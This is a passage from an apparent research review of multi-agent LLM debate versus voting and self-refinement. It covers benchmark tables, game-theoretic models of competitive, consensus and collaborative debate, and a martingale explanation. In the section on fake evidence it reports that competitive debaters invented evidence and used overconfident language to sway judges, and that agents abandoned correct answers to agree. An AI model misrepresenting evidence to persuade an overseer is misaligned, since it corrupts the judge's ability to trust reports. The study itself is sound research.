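| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

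When both debaters and the judge were copies of one model, the negative side won more often. The difference was small enough to be chance with GPT-3.5, but not with GPT-4. Liang and colleagues consider this a good sign, because on these sentences the affirmative side tends to make the obvious mistake and the negative side corrects it. But the negative side speaks last, so a judge that favoured the latest argument would produce the same pattern.

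In the last two rows, the GPT-4 judge mostly chose the GPT-4 debater. Liang and colleagues conclude that a judge prefers its own model, and recommend using one model for all the roles or a judge that differs from both debaters. But GPT-4 was also the better translator, so a fair judge would have chosen it more often too. A GPT-3.5 judge with the same mixed pairs would have helped to separate the explanations, and the table has no such row. (In a separate test, strong debaters with a weak judge did better than the reverse.)

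### Later tests of opposition

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, also ran the design on GPT-3.5. On a 50-question version of the trick arithmetic, its best score was 52%, compared with 56% for voting and 50% for a single agent. This is very weak evidence of a failed replication. The standard error is about seven points, and guessing would score 50% because Smit and colleagues had turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the tempting wrong one.

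On average across all their datasets, which included medical and science questions, the answer after the debate was less accurate than the first agent's opening answer. They attribute this to the second agent, which contradicts the first even when the first is right. Prompts that asked for more agreement improved the results considerably, which fits Liang and colleagues' finding that moderate disagreement works best.

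A newer comparison is also unfavourable. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the original code for both kinds of debate on up to 500 questions from each of seven text benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One answer | Peer debate | Opposed-sides debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
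| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Opposed-sides debate did worse than a single plain answer with every model. Li and colleagues observe that the loss shrinks as models improve, but the trend is weak, since GPT-4o mini had the best single answers and still lost six points. Part of the loss may come from small models failing to follow the debate procedure. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 75.0% with a single answer to 40.6% with opposed-sides debate, while the 14-billion-parameter version went from 79.8% to 80.4%. All five models are small or fairly old by 2026 standards, so the size of the loss may differ for current models.

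Liang's design adds both a judge and an opponent. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge without assigned sides. On MMLU-Pro, a judge raised the accuracy of two debating copies of Qwen3-32B from 66.6% to 71.1%, but with three copies it added only 0.7 points. A likely reason is that two agents that still disagree have no majority, so they need a judge to break the tie. Some of the benefit attributed to opposition may therefore come from the judge.

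Yao and colleagues also varied the debaters' manner on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that values harmony above accuracy. Pairs of peacemakers usually did worst, and the best pairs often combined a troublemaker with a peacemaker. But the effect was small. Two Qwen agents without a judge scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA whatever their manner, less than the 85.5% that a single Qwen agent scored.

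Telling models to disagree may mostly change what they say about each other's arguments. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 political and social questions. Under friendly instructions, between 71% and 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, depending on the team. Under hostile instructions, which asked the models to stress-test each other's positions, this fell to between 10% and 19%. Yet in every team, the models' final answers matched their first in more than 92% of cases. These questions have no correct answer, so keeping a position isn't a mistake. But if debaters rarely change their minds, any benefit of opposition has to come through a judge who reads the arguments.

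### Competition, consensus and collaboration as games

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind ReConcile, try to explain the failures in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* by comparing what three debate protocols reward. In a competitive debate, each agent tries to win over the judge. In a consensus-seeking debate, which is how they classify peer debate, the agents try to agree. In a collaborative debate, the agents try to give the judge useful information.

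The theory covers a question with two possible answers. Y is the correct answer, X₀ is the debaters' initial answers and reasoning, and M is everything they say afterwards. R(Z) is the lowest error rate an ideal judge could achieve with information Z. A message helps this judge only if debaters are more likely to send it when one answer is true than when the other is. Suppose the judge infers from the initial answers that a text is 60% likely to contain an error, which is odds of 3 to 2. A message that debaters are twice as likely to send if the text contains an error as if it doesn't will double the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A message they are equally likely to send in both cases leaves the probability at 60%.

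**Competition.** Debater A's payoff is the probability that the judge's verdict, Y_J, is the answer A defends:

u_A = P(Y_J = Y_A | m_A, X₀, earlier messages)

B's payoff has the same form for the opposite answer. Neither payoff depends on the truth, so the most persuasive argument for an answer is just as useful to its defender when the answer is false. If lying costs nothing, the game always has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which the messages carry no information about Y. Game theorists call this babbling. The first proposition is

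V_cop = min_J max_e P(J(X₀, M_e) ≠ Y) = R(X₀)

where e ranges over the equilibria and M_e is the resulting debate. In words, even the best judge, facing the worst equilibrium, does no better than with the initial answers alone. An ideal judge does no worse either, since it can ignore the debate.

**Consensus.** Both agents receive the same payoff, the probability that they agree, P(Y_A = Y_B | X₀, earlier messages). Chen and colleagues write Φ(M) for the part of the discussion that survives because both accept it. The second proposition is

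R(X₀, Φ(M)) ≥ R(X₀, M)

An ideal judge can't do better with only part of the discussion than with all of it. It does worse if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have reversed its verdict.

**Collaboration.** Each agent's payoff is the information that its message adds about the correct answer:

u_i = I(Y; m_i | X₀, earlier messages)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much the message reduces uncertainty about Y. The third proposition is

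V_col ≤ R(X₀) = V_cop

where V_col is the error rate of the best judge in the best equilibrium. Chen and colleagues add that collaboration is strictly better whenever the messages contain any information about Y, which is slightly too strong. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer, and every message moves this to either 85% or 95%. The messages are informative, but the verdict never changes and the error rate stays at 10%.

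Chen and colleagues derive the ranking V_col ≤ V_cos ≤ V_cop from the three propositions, with collaboration best and competition worst. But the comparison is uneven because it uses the worst equilibrium for competition and the best ones for the other two. The proof would no longer put competition last if it used the best equilibrium for all three. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a worst case and is compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped weak judges oversee stronger models.

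The result also depends heavily on the assumption that speakers can lie without penalty. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), a work of economic theory, reaches a similar conclusion under that assumption. The audience can always ignore one of two competing speakers, so competition can't guarantee an improvement in every equilibrium. The argument doesn't carry over when misreporting is penalized. A judge that can look up a quotation in the source can penalize at least some lies, so competition may work much better where the judge can check claims.

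The case for collaboration has a different weakness. It defines the agents as having the goal of informing the judge, which assumes most of the conclusion, since agents with that goal will inform the judge if they can. The practical difficulty is giving a language model that goal. In these experiments, a prompt describes the goal, but the model isn't rewarded for reaching it. Chen and colleagues suggest training models for this goal as future work.

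### Fake evidence and lost disagreements

The transcripts support the theory's account of how debates go wrong, whether or not its proofs hold. Chen and colleagues found that competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements to create fake evidence and used overconfident language, such as calling a sound response "fundamentally flawed". In consensus-seeking debates, agents repeated each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking them. Strong agents gave up correct judgements to agree with weaker ones, and the agents settled their disagreements largely without regard to who was right. On questions where the two agents initially disagreed, an independent rater found the largest share of contradicted claims in the competitive debates and the largest share of supported claims in the collaborative ones.

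The main experiment used RealMistake, a benchmark for finding errors in responses that language models have written. The responses came from GPT-4, which had to write mathematics problems to a specification, check claims against evidence, or decide whether a question was answerable. The score is F2, which combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that really contain an error) with recall R (the share of faulty responses that the system flags):

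F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

It gives much more weight to recall. The table shows the average over the three tasks, in percent. The first model in each pair also served as the judge, and the column for Liang's design shows results from two personas with opposed roles.

| Pair | Better model alone | Liang's design | Competition | Consensus | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 68.0 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
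| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 68.8 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 53.4 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 47.8 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 49.6 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 32.1 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Collaboration scored highest of the three protocols for all six pairs and beat the better single model for four. Both competitive designs did worse than the better single model every time. In ten repeated runs on the first four pairs, collaboration led competition by 12 to 37 points and consensus by only 0.6 to 2.6. The first two rows use the same two models, yet competition scored 24 points higher with Llama as the judge. So part of the problem must be how easily a particular judge is swayed.

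The F2 scores make collaboration look better than it was. About 62% of the responses contain an error, so a program that flagged every response would average about 89, more than any system in the table. For two of the tasks, the mathematics problems and answerability, the published scores are enough to work out how many responses each system flagged. These are the totals for the first pair, over 280 responses:

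| | Responses flagged | Errors caught, of 174 | Correct verdicts, of 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 236 | 153 | 176 |
| Competition | 128 | 88 | 154 |
| Consensus | 247 | 160 | 179 |
| Collaboration | 255 | 165 | 181 |
| Flag everything | 280 | 174 | 174 |

Competition still did clearly worst, because its debaters persuaded the judge to pass many faulty responses. Collaboration gave only five more correct verdicts than GPT-4o mini alone, and seven more than flagging every response would have. It caught more errors mainly by flagging more responses.

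The two protocols also differ in more than the debaters' goal. The collaborative protocol skips the debate when the initial answers agree, whereas the competitive one makes one debater defend an answer that neither agent gave. When Chen and colleagues added the same shortcut to competition, its scores rose but stayed below those of collaboration. The collaborative prompt also instructs debaters to state their confidence, name a possible flaw in their own argument, and quote the task, and a program then checks that each quotation is exact. Because the collaborative protocol still assigns the two debaters opposite answers, the results are evidence against telling models to win, but much weaker evidence about the effect of giving them opposite sides.

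Without the quotation check, the confidence statements and the self-criticism, collaboration's average fell only from about 86 to 85.6. The score fell from 89.0 to 84.1 on fact checking, where quotations are most useful, but rose from 79.7 to 82.8 on answerability. This stripped-down version was no better than ordinary peer debate (consensus) in the main results, which scored about 85 with these two models, whichever was the judge. Chen and colleagues instead compare it with scores of 57.3 for competition and 75.4 for consensus, which would make the collaborative instructions very valuable by themselves.

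## Does debate beat voting at the same cost?

In an early test on GSM8K, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) gave debate and voting the same number of generations. A debate of three agents over two rounds did no better than voting, according to Wunderlich and colleagues' description of the test. Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the same result, at least for questions with short answers. But Wunderlich and colleagues themselves found debate slightly ahead of voting, and mixture-of-agents ahead of both.

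### Voting with the same generations, or fewer

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debates that used more generations. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the vote counted those answers. The debates started from the same answers and added two, three or five rounds of revision, so a debate with two rounds used 15 generations, compared with five for voting. In the full design, each agent read all the other agents' answers, and in the sparse design it read only some of them. In the centralized design, one central agent merged the answers in every round. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

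| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Full debate, two revisions | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Full debate, three revisions | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Full debate, five revisions | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, two revisions | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralized debate, two revisions | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting's lead with Qwen comes entirely from one benchmark, a set of 100 arithmetic expressions. Voting got 99% of these right, a single answer 81%, and the two-revision debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. The arithmetic result also conflicts with that of Du and colleagues, who found that debate beat voting by more on arithmetic than on GSM8K. With Llama, however, voting still leads when arithmetic is excluded, with 69.7% against 67.4% for the best debate. Voting also used a third as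 many generations as debate, so even equal accuracy favors voting.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting using nine generations per question for each. In the debate, three copies of a model answered independently in the first round, then debated for two more. The vote used nine independent samples from the same model. They tested 23 open-weight models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, using the same 100 questions per benchmark for every method.

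| Average accuracy, % | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points wherever the models had room to improve. It matched voting on three benchmarks and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Larger teams didn't change this. Across teams of three, five and seven agents, the average difference between debate and a vote of the same size was 0.06 points. Both methods wrote about the same number of tokens, but because of the rereading, debate processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

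Ferreira and colleagues also had the models write biographies of 40 computer scientists, and measured the share of checkable claims that a reference article supported. The share was 64.6% for nine independent biographies pooled together and 55.6% for biographies written in debate. This suggests that reading other agents' biographies made the writing less accurate, although a reader couldn't use a pool of nine texts as an answer. Du and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-3.5 and a different score.

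Choi and colleagues found that debate had almost no effect on the quality of summaries. On 30 news articles, the best agent's word overlap with a reference summary was 0.276 alone and between 0.269 and 0.283 in debate.

### What each further round adds

Ferreira and colleagues tested ten teams of three different models, varying the number of debate rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the first row the models only vote, and each later row adds one exchange.

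| Rounds | Generations | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 74.1 | 79.2 | 84.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.3 | 93.2 | 76.4 | 81.0 | 87.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 87.4 |
| 4 | 12 | 99.2 | 94.3 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 99.2 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 78.6 | 87.0 |

The first exchange raises the average by 2.6 points, and the next three together change it by less than half a point. Accuracy keeps rising slowly on GSM8K but falls on CommonsenseQA after the second round. In the full and sparse debates of Choi and colleagues, average accuracy also fell when the number of revisions rose from two to three, and again from three to five.

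This makes three agents for three rounds a rather weak version of debate, since a third of its generations go to a last round that adds 0.2 points. Four agents for two rounds would use eight generations and might do better against a nine-sample vote, but Ferreira and colleagues did not test this with copies of one model.

Debate corrects more mistakes than it introduces. In the debates Ferreira and colleagues ran, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Debate still fails to beat voting because voting over the same number of independent generations raises accuracy at least as much.

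### Overflowing transcripts and unreadable answers

Some apparent failures of debate come from the test set-up, such as a context window that is too small. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the reply. Whoever runs the model can set it below the model's own limit to save memory. If three agents each write 5,000 tokens of reasoning per round, every agent's prompt grows to about 15,000 tokens in the second round and 30,000 in the third. A window of 16,000 tokens then leaves almost no room for a reply in the second round and none in the third.

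In the first runs of Ferreira and colleagues, five models that write long reasoning had context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the transcript filled the window, they returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. When seven copies of Qwen3.5 27B debated, at least 93% of the final replies were empty on GSM8K, on MMLU and in the biographies. Debate trailed voting by an average of 1.84 points in these first runs, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points after the researchers repeated the affected runs with windows of 131,000 tokens. The accuracy figures alone would not have shown that overflow caused nearly all of the original gap.

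A larger context window only delays the problem. When three agents could each think for up to 40,000 tokens, the third-round prompts reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, leaving little room for a reply in even the largest window.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, debate initially led voting by 3.2 points. But their software had failed to recognise some reasoning models and limited them to 4,096 tokens of thinking. This hurt voting more, because independent answers often broke off mid-derivation, while debaters could build on one another's answers and finish sooner. With the full allowance of 40,960 tokens, voting scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%. Counting only output, debate was then more efficient on these questions, typically writing 0.6 times as many tokens as voting for about the same accuracy.

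A limit on reply length can distort the comparison in the other direction. In *The Cost of Consensus*, copies of Ministral 3 8B first debated hard MMLU questions with a limit of 350 tokens per reply. Reading the other agents' reasoning made their replies longer, and by the third round 82% of them were cut off before stating an answer. Debate scored 40.7%, against 67.0% for agents that revised alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the scores were 62.0% and 65.3%, so most of the gap had come from truncated replies.

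Unreadable answers may also make voting look better than it is. When Choi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, single answers from the 32B model were right only 75.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the 7B model. It would be strange for the larger model to be worse at school mathematics. A vote over five of its answers scored 94.3%, so the failures must have been scattered across different questions. That looks more like cut-off or badly formatted answers than problems the model couldn't solve. If so, much of the vote's gain came from outvoting those answers. Full debate scored 94.0%, so it corrected them almost as well.

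Wunderlich and colleagues largely avoid the problem. After each method finishes, they add a closing prompt and take the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so every run produces a valid choice.

### Where debate and merging came out ahead

Wunderlich and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They tried many settings of each method, up to about 20 times the cost of one answer, and compared the best settings. The table's cost column is calculated from their time formulas, assuming answers of equal length and leaving out the time to read the question. The intervals use their formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of questions.

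| Method | Generations | Cost, in single answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 1 | 64.3% | 61.3–67.3% |
| Vote over ten samples | 10 | 10 | 68.7% | 65.8–71.6% |
| Debate, four agents, two rounds | 8 | 9 | 70.0% | 67.2–72.8% |
| Mixture-of-agents, three proposers, two layers | 4 | 4 | 70.1% | 67.3–72.9% |
| Mixture-of-agents, five proposers, four layers | 16 | 20 | 71.4% | 68.6–74.2% |

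Debate scores 1.3 points higher than voting at about the same cost. The larger mixture beats voting by 2.7 points at twice the cost, but the extra cost probably doesn't explain the lead, because voting had stopped improving at around ten samples. The small mixture is more impressive because it scores higher than voting at less than half the cost, with one merge of three drafts. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is below about three times the cost of one answer, because that is too little for a useful merge.

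The intervals for voting, debate and mixtures all overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. The methods answered the same questions, so the comparison depends on how often one method was right and the other wrong. The larger mixture got 27 more questions right than the vote. If the two differed in this way on 100 of the 1,000 questions, that lead is 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. If they differed on 200, it is 1.9 standard errors. Debate's lead of 13 questions could be chance in either case.

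There is also reason to expect these leads to shrink in a repeat, because Wunderlich and colleagues chose each method's best setting on the same questions they used to report its accuracy. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two numbers to vary and voting has one, so the multi-agent methods had more chances to score high by luck. However, neighbouring settings gave similar results, and mixture-of-agents also did best on a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which collects difficult reasoning tasks. The advantage of merging is probably real for this model, but its size is uncertain.

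None of the other comparisons here includes mixture-of-agents. The closest design is Choi and colleagues' centralized debate, in which one agent merges the others' answers. It did worst of all the designs they tested. With Qwen2.5 7B, it got only 43% of the arithmetic questions right after two revisions, though it matched the other designs on medical and commonsense questions. Perhaps a small model can't merge several calculations as reliably as a 70-billion-parameter model can, but the prompts also differed, and nobody has tested centralized debate and mixture-of-agents side by side.

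### Talking, or just trying again?

A debater gets a second attempt at the question and other agents' answers to read. *The Cost of Consensus* tests the effects of these separately. Ten copies of a model answered each question and revised their answers twice, then a vote decided the final answer. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers. In the second condition, it saw only its own earlier answer. In the third, it read nine agents' solutions to unrelated problems, which gave it a long prompt with no relevant advice. MMLU-Hard in the table covers five difficult subjects, such as college physics and formal logic.

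| Accuracy, % | One answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

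Revising alone scored higher than debate in all six rows, with the same number of generations and between a third and a half of the tokens. Qwen scored higher after reading solutions to the wrong problems than after reading relevant ones. So most of debate's improvement over a single answer here can't come from the other agents' advice.

Some of these gaps are less certain than they look. The first row uses the full set of 1,017 questions, but the others use 100 questions run three times, and the paper's significance tests count the repeats as new questions. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs with debate, and 68%, 64% and 68% when its agents revised alone. At a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.4, debate scored higher, with 61.7% against 60.0% for revising alone.

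The scores for one answer were also low because the first prompt limited the agents' explanations to four lines, which left no room for careful work until they revised. When a single Qwen agent had more space and an instruction to check its work, it scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens per question, while debate scored 60.7% with 17,401 tokens. On GSM-Hard, however, the longer single answer scored 43.5%, well below debate.

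This probably explains why Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about self-refinement. In their tests, it always scored below a single answer, even though it used more computation. Their model had already worked through the problem step by step in its first answer, so revising added little and gave it another chance to make a mistake. Their self-refinement also had no final vote to filter out bad revisions.

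Reasoning models may respond differently to debate. With ten copies of Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode, debate scored 90% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 87% for revising alone and 86% for a plain vote. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0%, revising alone 73.6% and the vote 73.0%. The methods differed by only a few percentage points on each test, and the plain vote used only a third of the generations.

### Saving debate for disputed questions

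A system could also vote first and debate only if the votes conflict. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this idea with two small models. Every method had a limit of 960 tokens per question. A single answer could use all of them, while a vote divided them among three answers. In the debate, two agents each wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator then decided. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages.

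| Accuracy, % | One answer | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

No method wins everywhere, and some of the scores reflect the budget more than the method. Each debater had only 192 tokens for its opening, which is probably too few to solve many GSM8K problems and may be why Llama's debates did so badly there. The vote's poor result with Ministral is also suspicious, and Hu and colleagues blame a temperature that was too high for arithmetic. On MuSiQue, all methods had the same limit, but Llama's vote typically wrote 26 tokens and its debate 518. At the prices of the time, debate cost 2.4 times as much per question.

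The more useful result comes from sorting Llama's 300 MuSiQue questions by how the three votes fell:

| Three votes | Questions | Vote correct | Debate correct | Debate fixed the vote's answer | Debate spoiled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

Debate was worthwhile only when all three answers differed. In those cases the vote was nearly always wrong already, so debate could do little harm. The pattern was weaker for Ministral, where debate corrected 14 answers and spoiled 9 when all three differed. But when all three answers differ, there is no majority, so a few more samples might have helped just as much. Hu and colleagues did not test this alternative, which would have used less compute.

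A system that debated only in the last group scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral. The best single method for each model scored 43.7% and 49.0%, and both gains are small enough to be due to chance. Choosing perfectly between vote and debate on every question would have scored 56.0% and 58.0%. Those scores are somewhat misleading, because a perfect choice between two separate votes would also beat either vote alone, as some questions come out right on one try and wrong on another.

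It is hard to tell when a majority is wrong. On 31 of the 47 questions where debate corrected Llama's answer, at least two votes had matched, so there was little sign of an error. Hu and colleagues asked Llama to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong and to say whether it would change that answer. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were correct.

### Why the comparisons disagree

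Revision should help more on hard questions, because a vote can't recover a correct answer that is less common than some wrong one. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their questions by how often a single answer was right. With 15 to 20 times the computation, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on the easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hard ones. These figures are averages over all their methods, including voting, so they don't show that debate in particular is better on hard questions.

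The results of Ferreira and colleagues count against this explanation. Debate and voting tied on GPQA Diamond, the hardest benchmark in these studies. On MMLU-Pro, which Wunderlich and colleagues also used, voting averaged 62.8% and debate 60.8%. The gap varied widely by model, from a 20-point lead for voting to a 15-point lead for debate, with a median lead of one point for voting. One model scored 78% alone but 53% in debate, which looks like another case of an overflowing transcript.

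Measuring cost differently would probably not change the accuracy comparison much. If Ferreira and colleagues had matched total tokens instead of generations, the vote could have used about 30 samples instead of nine. But Wunderlich and colleagues found that voting stopped improving at around ten samples, so the extra samples would probably have raised its accuracy very little. Counting tokens mostly changes how much more debate costs than voting when the two are equally accurate. Someone who pays for every token read therefore has good reason to prefer voting, more so than someone who pays mainly for machine time.

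The ability of the model looks like a better explanation. The published scores of Ferreira and colleagues allow a rough check. Ten of their 23 models scored at least 80% on MMLU alone. This is how the two groups did:

| Average accuracy, % | Ten stronger models, debate | Ten stronger models, vote | Other 13 models, debate | Other 13 models, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 95.3 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
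| MMLU | 87.4 | 86.0 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86.5 | 86.6 | 72.1 | 76.0 |

Voting's advantage comes from the weaker models. Among the stronger ones, debate is level or slightly ahead, and on MMLU it did at least as well as voting with all ten models. This pattern makes sense because a model that is often wrong gives the other models bad answers, and a model that can't recognize bad answers will adopt them. The pattern also fits the small lead for debate that Wunderlich and colleagues found with a 70-billion-parameter model.

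The evidence for this is thin. The split was not planned in advance, and each score is based on 100 questions. On GSM8K, debate's lead depends on three Qwen3.5 models whose nine-sample votes scored below their single answers, which suggests that the limit on thinking cut those votes short too. Without these three models, voting is about a point ahead on GSM8K, though debate keeps its lead on MMLU. Size alone also doesn't guarantee that a model will do better with debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% when its copies revised alone.

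None of these studies tested debate with the strongest models, which should give the best results if debate improves as models do. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because a leading model already answers nearly all of these benchmark questions correctly, which leaves almost nothing for debate to improve. A fair test of a leading model would need much harder questions and thousands of expensive runs.

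## Why can discussion leave accuracy where it was?

Debate often only matches the accuracy of voting, even though the agents change many of their answers. Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical theory of why. In it, reading other agents' answers raises or lowers an agent's belief in the correct answer, but these changes cancel out on average, so discussion doesn't make the agent more likely to be right.

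### Beliefs as counts

The theory represents an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer. On a question with two possible answers, an agent with counts (2, 1), correct answer first, is right with probability 2/3. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which has the counts as its parameters, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. On average, the chance of each answer is its share of the counts.)

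In each round, every agent answers, reads all the answers including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears. Suppose N identical agents each have a count of a for the correct answer, out of a total of S, so that p = a/S. If C of the N answers are correct, each agent's new belief in the correct answer is

p′ = (a + C) / (S + N)

Each answer is correct with probability p, so the expected value of C is Np. Since a = pS, the expected new belief is

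E[p′] = (pS + Np) / (S + N) = p

A sequence of random quantities with this property is called a martingale. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected next value equals the current one. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler may win or lose a lot, but the expected amount after the next bet equals the amount in hand. Because all the agents read the same answers, their counts are still identical after the round, and the same calculation applies to the next round.

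The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own answers, so the theory predicts no average gain from self-refinement either. The condition can fail when agents read only some of the others. An agent's expected belief then moves toward the average of those it reads, which may be closer to or further from the truth.

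### Three agents, one round

Take three identical agents with counts (2, 1). There are four possible results of the first round:

| Correct answers | Probability | New counts | Each agent's new chance of being right | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 5/6 | 92.6% |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 4/6 | 74.1% |
| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 3/6 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 2/6 | 25.9% |

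The four new chances of being right, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 2/3, the same as before the round. But the vote gets slightly worse. The probability that at least two of the three agents are right falls from 20/27, or 74.1%, to 72.4%, the weighted average of the last column.

The vote gets worse because the agents' errors are now correlated. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all three have read the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for the number of independent answers that N correlated answers are worth:

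N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' answers. In the example, it rises from 0 to 1/12, so three answers are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. If the rounds continued indefinitely, that number would fall to about 2.2, and the vote's accuracy would fall toward 70.6%. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found a similar loss of independence in real debates over twelve rounds. Debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection did.

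The effect reverses when the agents are usually wrong. With counts of (1, 2), the vote is right 25.9% of the time before the round and 27.6% after it. The theorem therefore applies to the average agent and doesn't rule out a better vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) overstates the theorem by describing it as a proof that debate can't beat majority voting in expectation. In the paper's own experiments, debate does relatively better on harder benchmarks, as this calculation would suggest, though the calculated effect is tiny.

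### How flat is the average in practice?

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds and described it as essentially flat. With Qwen2.5 7B, this is true on four of the seven benchmarks. On the other three, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic, and from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K.

The published figures also seem to start after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on the arithmetic questions, far above the 54.0% in the first listed round, so the biggest change may have happened by then. But some of these failures may be unreadable answers rather than wrong ones. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, and after two rounds the vote was right on 76% of the arithmetic questions even though the average agent was right on only 48.8%.

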